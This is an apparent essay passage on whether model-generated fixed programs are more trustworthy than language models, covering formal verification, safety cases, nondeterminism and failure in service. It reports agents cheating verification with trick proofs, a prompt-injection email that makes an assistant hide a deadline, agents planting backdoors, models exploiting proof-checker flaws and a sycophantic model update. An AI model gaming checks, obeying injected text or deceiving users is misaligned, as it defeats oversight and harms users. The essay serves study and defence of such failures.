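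In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code for programs that have to run inside an operating system. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as never touching another program's memory. The receiver's software uses the program and the policy to work out what needs proving, then checks the proof step by step. This check is mechanical, even if the proof was very hard to find. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that the program obeys the policy.

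The receiver therefore has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the producer. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that people can trust a generated program without trusting the model that wrote it.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their system runs many copies of an Anthropic model to write proofs for the proof checker Lean, using more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. The software freezes the statement to prove so the model can't replace it with an easier one. A separate tool then checks the finished proof and rejects it if it leaves a gap or adds an assumption that isn't on an approved list. The system doesn't accept a model's own report of success as evidence. Anyone with the same software can repeat the check.

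### How much can models verify?

*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as code, a specification and a proof. In Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), an automatic solver does much of the proving, with hints from the programmer. In Lean, the programmer or model builds the proof in steps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported that language models solved 82.2% of its tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

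Models have improved very quickly since then. Ganguly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, without extra training, to prove or disprove the statement in each of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark.

Many of these tasks are small, however. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that programs in typical Dafny benchmarks average 19 lines. Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test from Rust programs. Software translates the programs into Lean and keeps details of real machines, such as the maximum size of whole numbers. Their system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. The researchers also generate some statements that are meant to be false, so the unproved statements are not necessarily all failures.

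*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects instead of single functions, using 43 real software projects converted into Lean with 2,705 specifications. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Newer models would probably do better.

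The proofs were much longer than the code. The median project by GPT-5.5 had about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Agents sometimes made the proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm that was correct but less efficient. They also cheated. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grading software rejected its proof as a trick.

Ye and colleagues also let agents challenge the benchmark. If an agent proved that no program could meet a specification, the researchers reviewed it. This uncovered several errors that people had missed when they reviewed the specifications, all of which had been checked by a person. But the method can find only specifications that are impossible to meet, so it would miss one that is too easy, such as the rule that accepts a dose of zero.

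Finally, a proof covers only one version of the program. A talk by Lean (2026) describes this as a weakness of Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used on their decision trees. When people used Z3 to verify whole programs, minor edits to the code broke the proofs. Using AI to write proofs cheaply should make it easier to repair them after each change.

### Where bugs remained in verified software

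CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results give different answers, at least one compiler has a bug. The team found more than 325 bugs, mostly in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

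The parts of CompCert that make code run faster have proofs, and testing found no bugs in them. The bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Another fault was in CompCert's mathematical description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have.

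A 2026 experiment had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. By itself, that theorem would also hold for a program that compresses nothing. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the proofs and having a Claude agent attack the code. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program 105 million times on altered inputs.

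They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. That code used the size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that this code works. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number the computer can hold, the sum overflows to 23, and the program can then write a huge amount of data into a 23-byte space. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind.

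It isn't always clear what a company has verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (February 2026) reported security flaws in libcrux, a library that the company Cryspen advertised as formally verified. Cryspen replied that no one had found bugs "in the verified code" (quoted in Symbolic Software, 2026), which Symbolic Software disputes. Even if Cryspen is right, a customer who runs the whole library is exposed to flaws in any part of it.

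Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two flaws in its kernel, the core that checks whether proofs are valid. Either flaw let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). That flaw didn't affect Comparator, the separate tool that Ganguly and colleagues use for their final check, but the other flaw did, according to later notes from Lean (2026).

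On 25 July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, appeared online. It exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. Openwall (2026) reports that the kernel accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda didn't have the same flaw, but a proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once. Lean's developers released a fix three days later.

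People are unlikely to trigger such flaws in a proof checker by accident, so the flaws give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. But proof-carrying code is meant to protect people from dishonest producers, and a very capable model could look for flaws in the checker instead of writing a correct program. Using several checkers makes this harder, and so does keeping each one small.

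### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

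For the warehouse cart, the world model would describe how the cart brakes, and the specification would be that the cart never hits a wall. Without a world model, engineers can prove which commands the controller sends but not what happens to the cart. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would need to predict what people do with the advice, and the specification would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how difficult both would be.

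In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that software for the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal bugs, but not that the lander would land or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework has only moved the problem, because engineers still have to show that the world model is accurate.

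*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be inexact and still be true. As with the cart's brakes, engineers can assume the worst case, and the proof then covers every better one. Similarly, the post says that predicting exactly how a virus would affect a patient is infeasible, but engineers might be able to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A test this cautious would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The post also recommends monitoring the system in service and switching to a simpler backup when the world stops matching the model.

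This is a good answer when engineers know the worst case. Often they have to estimate it, and errors then add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. To show that ε is below 0.1%, engineers would have to compare the model with reality about 3,000 times, in conditions like those in service, and find no errors. So a proof about a physical system still depends on test evidence, which can fail as the shop's did after Christmas.

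The response also considers an AI that hides something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. It proposes asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give that answer or refuse. This could work for some calculations, but not for a generator that writes programs, since countless programs meet any given specification.

The post accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and suggests using it for power grids and supply chains instead. These uses are valuable but much narrower than those of the general-purpose AI systems that worry many of the framework's supporters.

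### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this framework since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme, originally led by Dalrymple, that has changed a great deal. The programme initially aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

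In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority.

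Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says the change was also made because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, also provides for a team of attackers to test the products with AI tools.

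HACMS, an earlier US military programme, is a good precedent for this work. Its verified software held up against sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs took too much labour for most projects, but AI may change that. ARIA's programme ends in 2027. ARIA doesn't present its new direction as a response to Dickson, but Dickson's objection is weakest for software, because engineers can describe software far more exactly than a warehouse floor or a patient.

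### What a safety case must contain

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to provide a safety case, instead of releasing a system because nobody has found a serious fault. A safety case states what the system is for, what could go wrong, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. For the dose calculator, it might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
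|---|---|---|
| No dose exceeds 1,000 mg | A proof, checked by two independent tools | The limit itself |
| The formula suits these patients | A pharmacist's review and past prescriptions | Patients unlike those in the records |
| The weight is in kilograms | A fixed unit on the form and a warning if the weight is unusual for the patient's age | An error too small to trigger the warning |
| The running program matches the one in the proof | A verified compiler and tests of the finished program | The hardware or the runtime |

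The proof supports only the first claim in the table, and a patient could still get the wrong dose if any of the others were false. A fixed program makes that first claim easier to support. If a language model calculated doses directly, the hospital would have no comparable proof unless it added fixed code to cap the result, and it would still have to check the units and whether the formula was suitable.

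DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to qualify a tool, such as a code generator, if they use it to replace or reduce a required step without verifying the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how. For a tool that generates the most critical flight software, developers must document the tool's requirements, design and tests about as thoroughly as those of the flight software. Developers probably could not do this for a language model, because nobody can trace its billions of parameters back to a list of requirements.

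Developers can instead leave the generator unqualified and verify the code it writes as if a person had written it. They must link the code to the requirements and base their tests on those requirements. For the most critical software, the tests must run every statement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the tests never run some of the code, developers must add the missing tests or requirements, justify the code, or remove it. This is a useful defence against generated code that no requirement calls for, such as a line that approves order 1042.

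A tool that replaces some of this checking may itself need qualification, because it could miss an error. The standard is usually less demanding than for a code generator, since a checking tool can't put new errors into the aircraft's software. A team could therefore let a language model write both the code and the proof, and qualify a small proof checker instead of the model.

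## How do fixed programs and language models fail in service?

Evidence gathered before release covers only what engineers thought of at the time. In service, inputs change, some users attack the system, and someone has to repair it when it goes wrong. A fixed program has advantages over a language model under attack and in repair, but it handles changing inputs less well. Repeatability is the advantage people mention most often, but the two differ in it less than they seem to.

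### Why a model can answer the same question differently

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at that setting. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions. Those models are old, but the cause of the variation is still present in most services today.

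The cause starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. A prompt sent at a busy time therefore gets slightly different rounding from the same prompt sent at night. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output then builds on a different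 token.

The Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers were the same. It also takes longer: in a test with a smaller model, the Lab's server needed 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

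Later systems have tried to reduce this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang lowered the loss of throughput to about 34%. But Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down the other requests running with it. With 11 requests running together, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 had to go through the slower code.

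Their own system generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token comes out differently, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the batches the same shape, so that most of the ordinary fast code gives repeatable results.

A company can therefore have a deterministic language model if it pays for the extra computing and controls the equipment. The equipment matters because changing the number or type of processors can also change the answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows. Gond and colleagues suggest that cost is why most deterministic inference is still done for debugging and verification.

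Fixed programs aren't always deterministic either. AutoHarness's Minesweeper program breaks ties at random, and a program that reads the clock or a stock table can give different answers to the same input on different days.

A deterministic program can still be wrong. A scaffold calculator, for example, can divide by the wrong number. Variation can even be useful, because three different answers from a model to the same question show that the case is doubtful, while a faulty program gives the same wrong answer every time.

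Someone who reads a short program can predict how it will handle inputs it has never received. Suppose the shop makes its refund model deterministic, so the email about the cracked kettle gets the same decision every time. If the next customer writes "there's a crack in the lid", the shop still has to run the model to find out what it will decide. If the fixed program searches for "cracked", "broken" and "leaks", a reader can tell that it will pass this email to staff, along with any future email that contains none of those words.

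### How often prompt injection works

Foresight is most valuable against people who choose inputs to cause trouble. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions planted in its input. The injection is indirect if the instructions are in material the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, such as an email or a web page.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only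 if the model's final reply gave no sign of it.

Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-step attacks. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Successes in the competition kept accumulating at a steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

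Those models date from late 2025, and results from 2026 tests are mixed. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email worked between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks through a group chat worked on every model tested. The group chat result suggests that the software passing messages to the models was partly responsible. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), attacks on models with no added defences succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. They succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

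The best recent models probably do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has a reason to publicise such results, but a successful attack is easy to demonstrate. No published test shows that a general-purpose model resists every attack.

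A fixed program is immune to prompt injection because it contains nothing that could follow an injected instruction. A program with one bounded model call isn't immune, but the damage is limited. If the model only classifies a customer's reason for returning a kettle, for example, the most an attacker can do is change its answer from "changed mind" to "faulty" and get a refund.

A customer can also get an undeserved refund without any injection, by falsely claiming that the kettle is cracked. This works more easily on the fixed program than on a language model. Once one customer discovers that "leaks" produces a refund, everyone who hears about it can use the word, and it will work every time. A model that processes the whole email might flag a story that makes no sense. The shop can limit the damage with rules that don't depend on the customer's wording, such as requiring the customer to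 return the kettle before getting a refund.

The immunity also applies only at run time. Some of the competition's scenarios had a coding agent insert a backdoor into the software it was working on. The shop's generator learns from old customer emails, and any customer could have written an instruction in one of them. A successful injection at that stage would affect every later decision, although people might find it in the code before release.

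### The PHP flaws

Fixed programs can also have serious security flaws. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in AI-assisted audits. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the flaws had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 and could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in.

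The developers had planned to announce the flaws together with the fixes, but details leaked early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes were out. Operators around the world took their websites offline as a precaution. Five days later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further serious flaw, which did not get an emergency fix.

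*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that these flaws had survived for years in code that anyone could read. A refund program written in PHP could have been correct in every line and still left the shop's server open to attack, just as the verified lean-zip program depended on a faulty runtime.

A program that searches text can also have flaws in its search patterns. Some regular expressions take exponentially longer to run as the text grows, so a single carefully written email could keep a server busy for hours. In July 2019, without any attack, one such pattern in a firewall rule overloaded the processors of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, and disrupted much of the web for 27 minutes.

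A service built on a language model also runs on ordinary software, so it has the conventional flaws and is also open to prompt injection. Removing the model eliminates prompt injection but not the other attacks, so the PHP case doesn't show that programs are as exposed as models.

Installing the October fixes removes those two flaws from a server. Developers can train a model to resist a particular injection, but nobody can yet show that the model will also resist a reworded one.

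AI will probably make the conventional flaws easier to find and exploit. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI emphasised that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but attackers may find the next ones first. The owner of a small program can at least have several models attack it before release, which is much harder to do thoroughly for a system as large as PHP.

### When the inputs change

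Programs also fail without any attacker, because the world stops matching the assumptions in the code. Engineers call a system brittle if it works well on the inputs they planned for and fails badly just outside them. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used to describe giving the details of a rusty old car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, which concluded that the car had measles. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs, can make a once reliable system fail by moving the inputs outside the range its engineers planned for.

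On 20 April 2020, a US oil contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. Storage was nearly full, and people who held the contract were paying others to take it. Trading software at the broker Interactive Brokers couldn't handle prices below zero, so some customers couldn't trade as the price fell. The company later paid customers more than $80 million in compensation. The contract's price had always been positive before then, so tests on past prices would not have revealed the fault.

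XCON, an expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, is the best-known example of what it takes to keep a program up to date. Customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and XCON checked whether the parts fitted together and whether any were missing. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders and was right at least 95% of the time.

But the company kept introducing new products, and each one could require new rules and changes to old ones. XCON started with fewer than 1,000 rules. In a 1987 paper on its maintenance, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Because the rules affected one another, changes became harder to make safely. The company developed a new language to organize the rules.

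A language model could now write those 12 changes in minutes, but people or good automatic tests would still have to check them. The difficulty Soloway and colleagues described was mainly in understanding how a change would affect everything else.

Language models often handle unfamiliar input much better than fixed programs do. If a customer writes in Polish that the lid is cracked, the refund program finds none of the words it looks for and passes the email to staff, while a language model can read it. When the shop starts selling headphones, customers will complain that they "won't pair", a phrase that the program's rules about kettles don't cover. Malik's system at Microsoft relied on this difference when it went back to using a model after a firmware update.

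Models drift too, sometimes when the inputs haven't changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Current models are far better at such questions, but a company that rents a model still depends on its provider's schedule, whereas the owner of a fixed program can keep it unchanged for as long as they want. The company can usually keep one version of the model for a while, but when the provider retires that version, the company has to test the next one.

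A failure is worse if nobody notices it. A program that passes unfamiliar emails to staff becomes less useful as the inputs drift, but it doesn't become more dangerous, and the shop can measure the change. If the share of emails going to staff rises from 20% to 35%, someone should look at the new ones. The program is dangerous when a word it matches no longer means what it did. Suppose the shop starts selling a board game called *Cracked*. Every customer who returns an unopened copy between day 31 and the end of the year, and mentions its name, gets a refund because the program treats the name as a report of damage. The share of emails going to staff doesn't rise, so that measure doesn't reveal the error.

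### One faulty file and 8.5 million computers

A mistake in the shop's program affects only one shop, but widely used software can fail in many places at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers around the world that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

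CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the fault to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The file's rules for recognising attacks could use 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, which made the program read past the end of its list of inputs. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

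CrowdStrike's tool for checking each file before release also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, and people had to repair them one at a time.

Because Falcon was deterministic, every computer that had the affected version and loaded the file failed in the same way. Determinism also made the fault easy to find. Installing the file on one ordinary test computer would very probably have revealed it, and engineers could afterwards reproduce the crash whenever they liked. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a few computers get each file first.

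Only a data file that the program used had changed that day, not the program itself. A shop would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it froze its refund program but let staff edit the list of search words without testing the changes.

A shared model concentrates risk in much the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had hundreds of millions of users, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The randomness in a model's answers gives little protection, because a model that mishandles a certain kind of request 30% of the time will do so at about that rate everywhere it is used.

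Partial failures can also last longer, because they are harder to recognise than a complete failure such as a computer that won't start. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. According to the company's account, one of them at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and 16% in the worst hour. The symptoms came and went, which confused the engineers, and they took weeks to diagnose the faults.

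Even companies that use different models may share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. If a thousand shops each generated their own program, the programs would vary more in their details, although a single generator would probably repeat some of its mistakes in all of them. The shops would have to update at different times to benefit much from that variety. The CrowdStrike failure was so large mainly because one supplier updated everybody at once, and a supplier of models can do the same.

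### Editing a line, or starting again

Suppose the shop discovers that its program grants refunds to people who write "it isn't cracked". A programmer can add a line that ignores "cracked" after "isn't". The shop then runs the old and new versions on 20,000 past emails and lists every decision that changed. If 37 changed, staff can read them all, and if the program is deterministic, the new line must have caused each change.

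A shop that uses a language model can start with an easier fix, which is to add a sentence to the model's instructions saying that a customer who denies a fault isn't reporting one. This would probably also handle "no cracks or anything", which the programmer's line would miss. But nobody can be sure that the model will always follow the sentence, or that adding it won't change other decisions. Unless the model runs deterministically, some decisions will change between the two runs by chance, and staff can't tell which ones. Retraining the model is slower, costs more, and can damage other things it had learned, as Guo and colleagues point out. Customers of a large provider often can't retrain the model themselves.

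Even small edits to code can be unsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration studied 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, or 79%, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. The study is old, but it covers the kind of software that people consider easy to fix.

The shop also loses the advantage of editing if it asks the generator for a whole new program. Reviewers who would have checked one changed line must then read the whole program, because it may get cases wrong that the old one got right. The shop also needs fresh test emails and, if it had a proof about the old code, a new proof. It may have to use a different generator if the model that wrote the first version is no longer available.

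Regenerating the program also brings back the build-time risks. The obvious examples to use for improving it are the emails it got wrong, and an attacker can add to these by writing an email that it will get wrong. To limit these risks, the shop can ask the generator for the smallest edit that fixes the problem, have a person approve it, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

An expert system like XCON, with 12 changes a day, would strain this arrangement. If a program needs new rules so often that nobody reviews them properly, the operator is in effect relying on the model that generates them again, only with a release delay. A bounded model call may then be the more transparent design, because people at least expect the model to be there and monitor it.

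### Changing a medical device

Regulators have had to decide how much new evidence a change requires. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, whether by editing code or retraining a model. FDA guidance from 2017 exempts many software changes that only restore a device to its approved specification or strengthen its security.

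Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make to a device, how they will test each one, and how they will deal with the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The law covers devices in general, but the FDA's guidance of December 2024 deals specifically with devices that use AI, since their makers often want to retrain them on new data.

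Such a plan suits retraining fairly well. A manufacturer can promise to keep the same inputs and purpose, train on data from newer patients, and release the retrained model only if it finds at least a stated share of the cases in an independent test. A plan for the dose calculator could allow new brand names for the same drug, provided the proof of the 1,000 mg limit still holds. Regeneration is harder to describe in advance because any line of the program might change. The manufacturer could treat it like retraining and rely on tests of the finished program, but it could then no longer argue that people can check exactly what changed.

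### Is a model-written program an "AI system"?

In the European Union, the first legal question is whether the refund program is an AI system. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" that carry out operations automatically. No person wrote the refund program's rules, so it isn't clear that the exclusion applies.

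The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Two points in the guidelines make it harder to argue that a program falls outside the Act because no model runs in service. First, they treat building and use as separate phases, don't require every element of the definition to be present in both, and connect the capacity to infer with the techniques used to build the system. Second, they give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, although doctors supplied the knowledge in them. But the guidelines exclude basic data processing and some traditional methods, such as a chess program that searches moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula.

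The guidelines don't specifically address code written by a language model. The most sensible distinction is probably between writing code and choosing rules. If the shop's manager sets a limit of 30 days and the generator turns it into code, a person has defined the rule. It would be strange to treat a payroll program as an AI system because its programmer used a coding assistant. If the generator studies thousands of past emails or patient records and picks the words and thresholds itself, the rules come from data, much like those of a machine-learned decision tree, which the Act is plainly meant to cover. Many generated programs would contain both kinds of rules.

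The answer matters little in practice for refunds, because the Act's heaviest duties fall on high-risk uses. Those include pricing health insurance and many medical devices, so a company that replaces a model with generated rules in one of these fields can't assume the Act no longer applies. It would help to record whether a person decided each rule or the generator found it in the data.

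## Could the approach extend to general-purpose AI?

A fixed program that ranks machines or sorts refund emails does one job, but the systems that worry AI safety researchers most are general-purpose and will attempt almost any task they are given. A few people have suggested replacing these systems with readable code too. The demonstrations so far are modest. One recognises a single class of flower, and another solves fewer than one in seven puzzles on a test that the best language model has nearly mastered.

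### An AI built from pull requests

The most detailed proposal is *Constructability* (2024), by Segerie and Gédéon of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. They would have a language model correct each error by editing code, instead of training a network to correct it. Suppose a housekeeping robot drops a wet plate. The model submits a pull request that changes the gripping function, tests and other models check the change, and people review it. Anyone can later look up when and why a line was added. Only the audited code goes into the robot, and the robot doesn't keep learning after deployment.

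They expect this to make a system's aims visible. If a machine meant to catch cobras starts breeding them to have more to catch, some part of its code must plan the breeding, and a reviewer could find that part. Where plain code is too hard to write, they would allow small neural networks that each do one narrow job. For example, separate networks could detect wheels, windows and car bodies, and code would combine their outputs to recognise a car.

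The model that writes the code would have to be excellent at programming, and Segerie and Gédéon accept that nobody can guarantee its safety. They would keep it in a laboratory under "AI control", meaning precautions designed to work even if the model is trying to do harm.

Segerie and Gédéon want to build general-purpose AI from separate functions rather than one program that does everything. Their example of an AI housekeeper would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. This follows Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal to get general abilities from many specialised services instead of a single general agent. Drexler's proposal is about dividing up the work, so each service could still be an opaque network, whereas Segerie and Gédéon also want people to be able to read each one. The AI company Conjecture has a related idea called cognitive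 software, in which engineers build large systems from small, readable components that call a language model when ordinary code can't do the job. Because these systems still use a language model at run time, they are closer to programs with bounded model calls than to fixed programs.

### How much can plain code do?

Like Skalse's, Segerie and Gédéon's case for feasibility depends partly on cheap labour. They cite a forecast that a company with a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, which they think is roughly the effort behind Google's codebase. They also point out that Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, so a program can improve a lot without getting much longer.

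Two of the other examples are less convincing. In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions, the scoring rules for training a robot, and these work better than ones written by experts. But the scoring rules are used to train a neural network, which then controls the robot. Eureka therefore shows that a model can write a goal in code, but not that it can write the skill of achieving that goal in code. Voyager comes closer, since it plays the video game Minecraft by writing functions and storing them in a library, but it still needs its language model during play to choose tasks and write new functions.

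*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) has since provided better evidence. Weng had a coding agent running GPT-5.4 write game-playing programs with no neural network. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An early program scored 387 and then got stuck in a loop, returning the ball along a path that hit no new bricks. The agent found the loop in a recording of the game and added a rule that aims slightly off-centre after a long spell without points, which raised the score to 507. A better rule for chasing fast, low balls raised it to 839, and two refinements for the late game raised it to 864, the highest score possible. Another program made a simulated four-legged robot walk roughly as well as trained networks usually do.

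Weng's results across 57 Atari games were uneven, however. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward, one program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 actions, using almost no information from the screen. Weng also can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in pure Python. A few lines of code can find Breakout's ball and paddle by their known colours, but a dog in a photograph has no such simple identifying feature.

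Robotics researchers often avoid the same difficulty by leaving perception out. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote one reusable program for each of 28 simulated environments. Each program must handle different numbers and arrangements of objects, but it receives a complete description of them and doesn't have to interpret images or language.

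Segerie and Gédéon ask whether a system can perform in a general, human-like way without being one large network, a question they call "non-connectionism scalability". They would like to see plain code, or a hybrid of code and small networks, that beats AlphaZero at Go or GPT-2 at producing text. No such system seems to exist yet.

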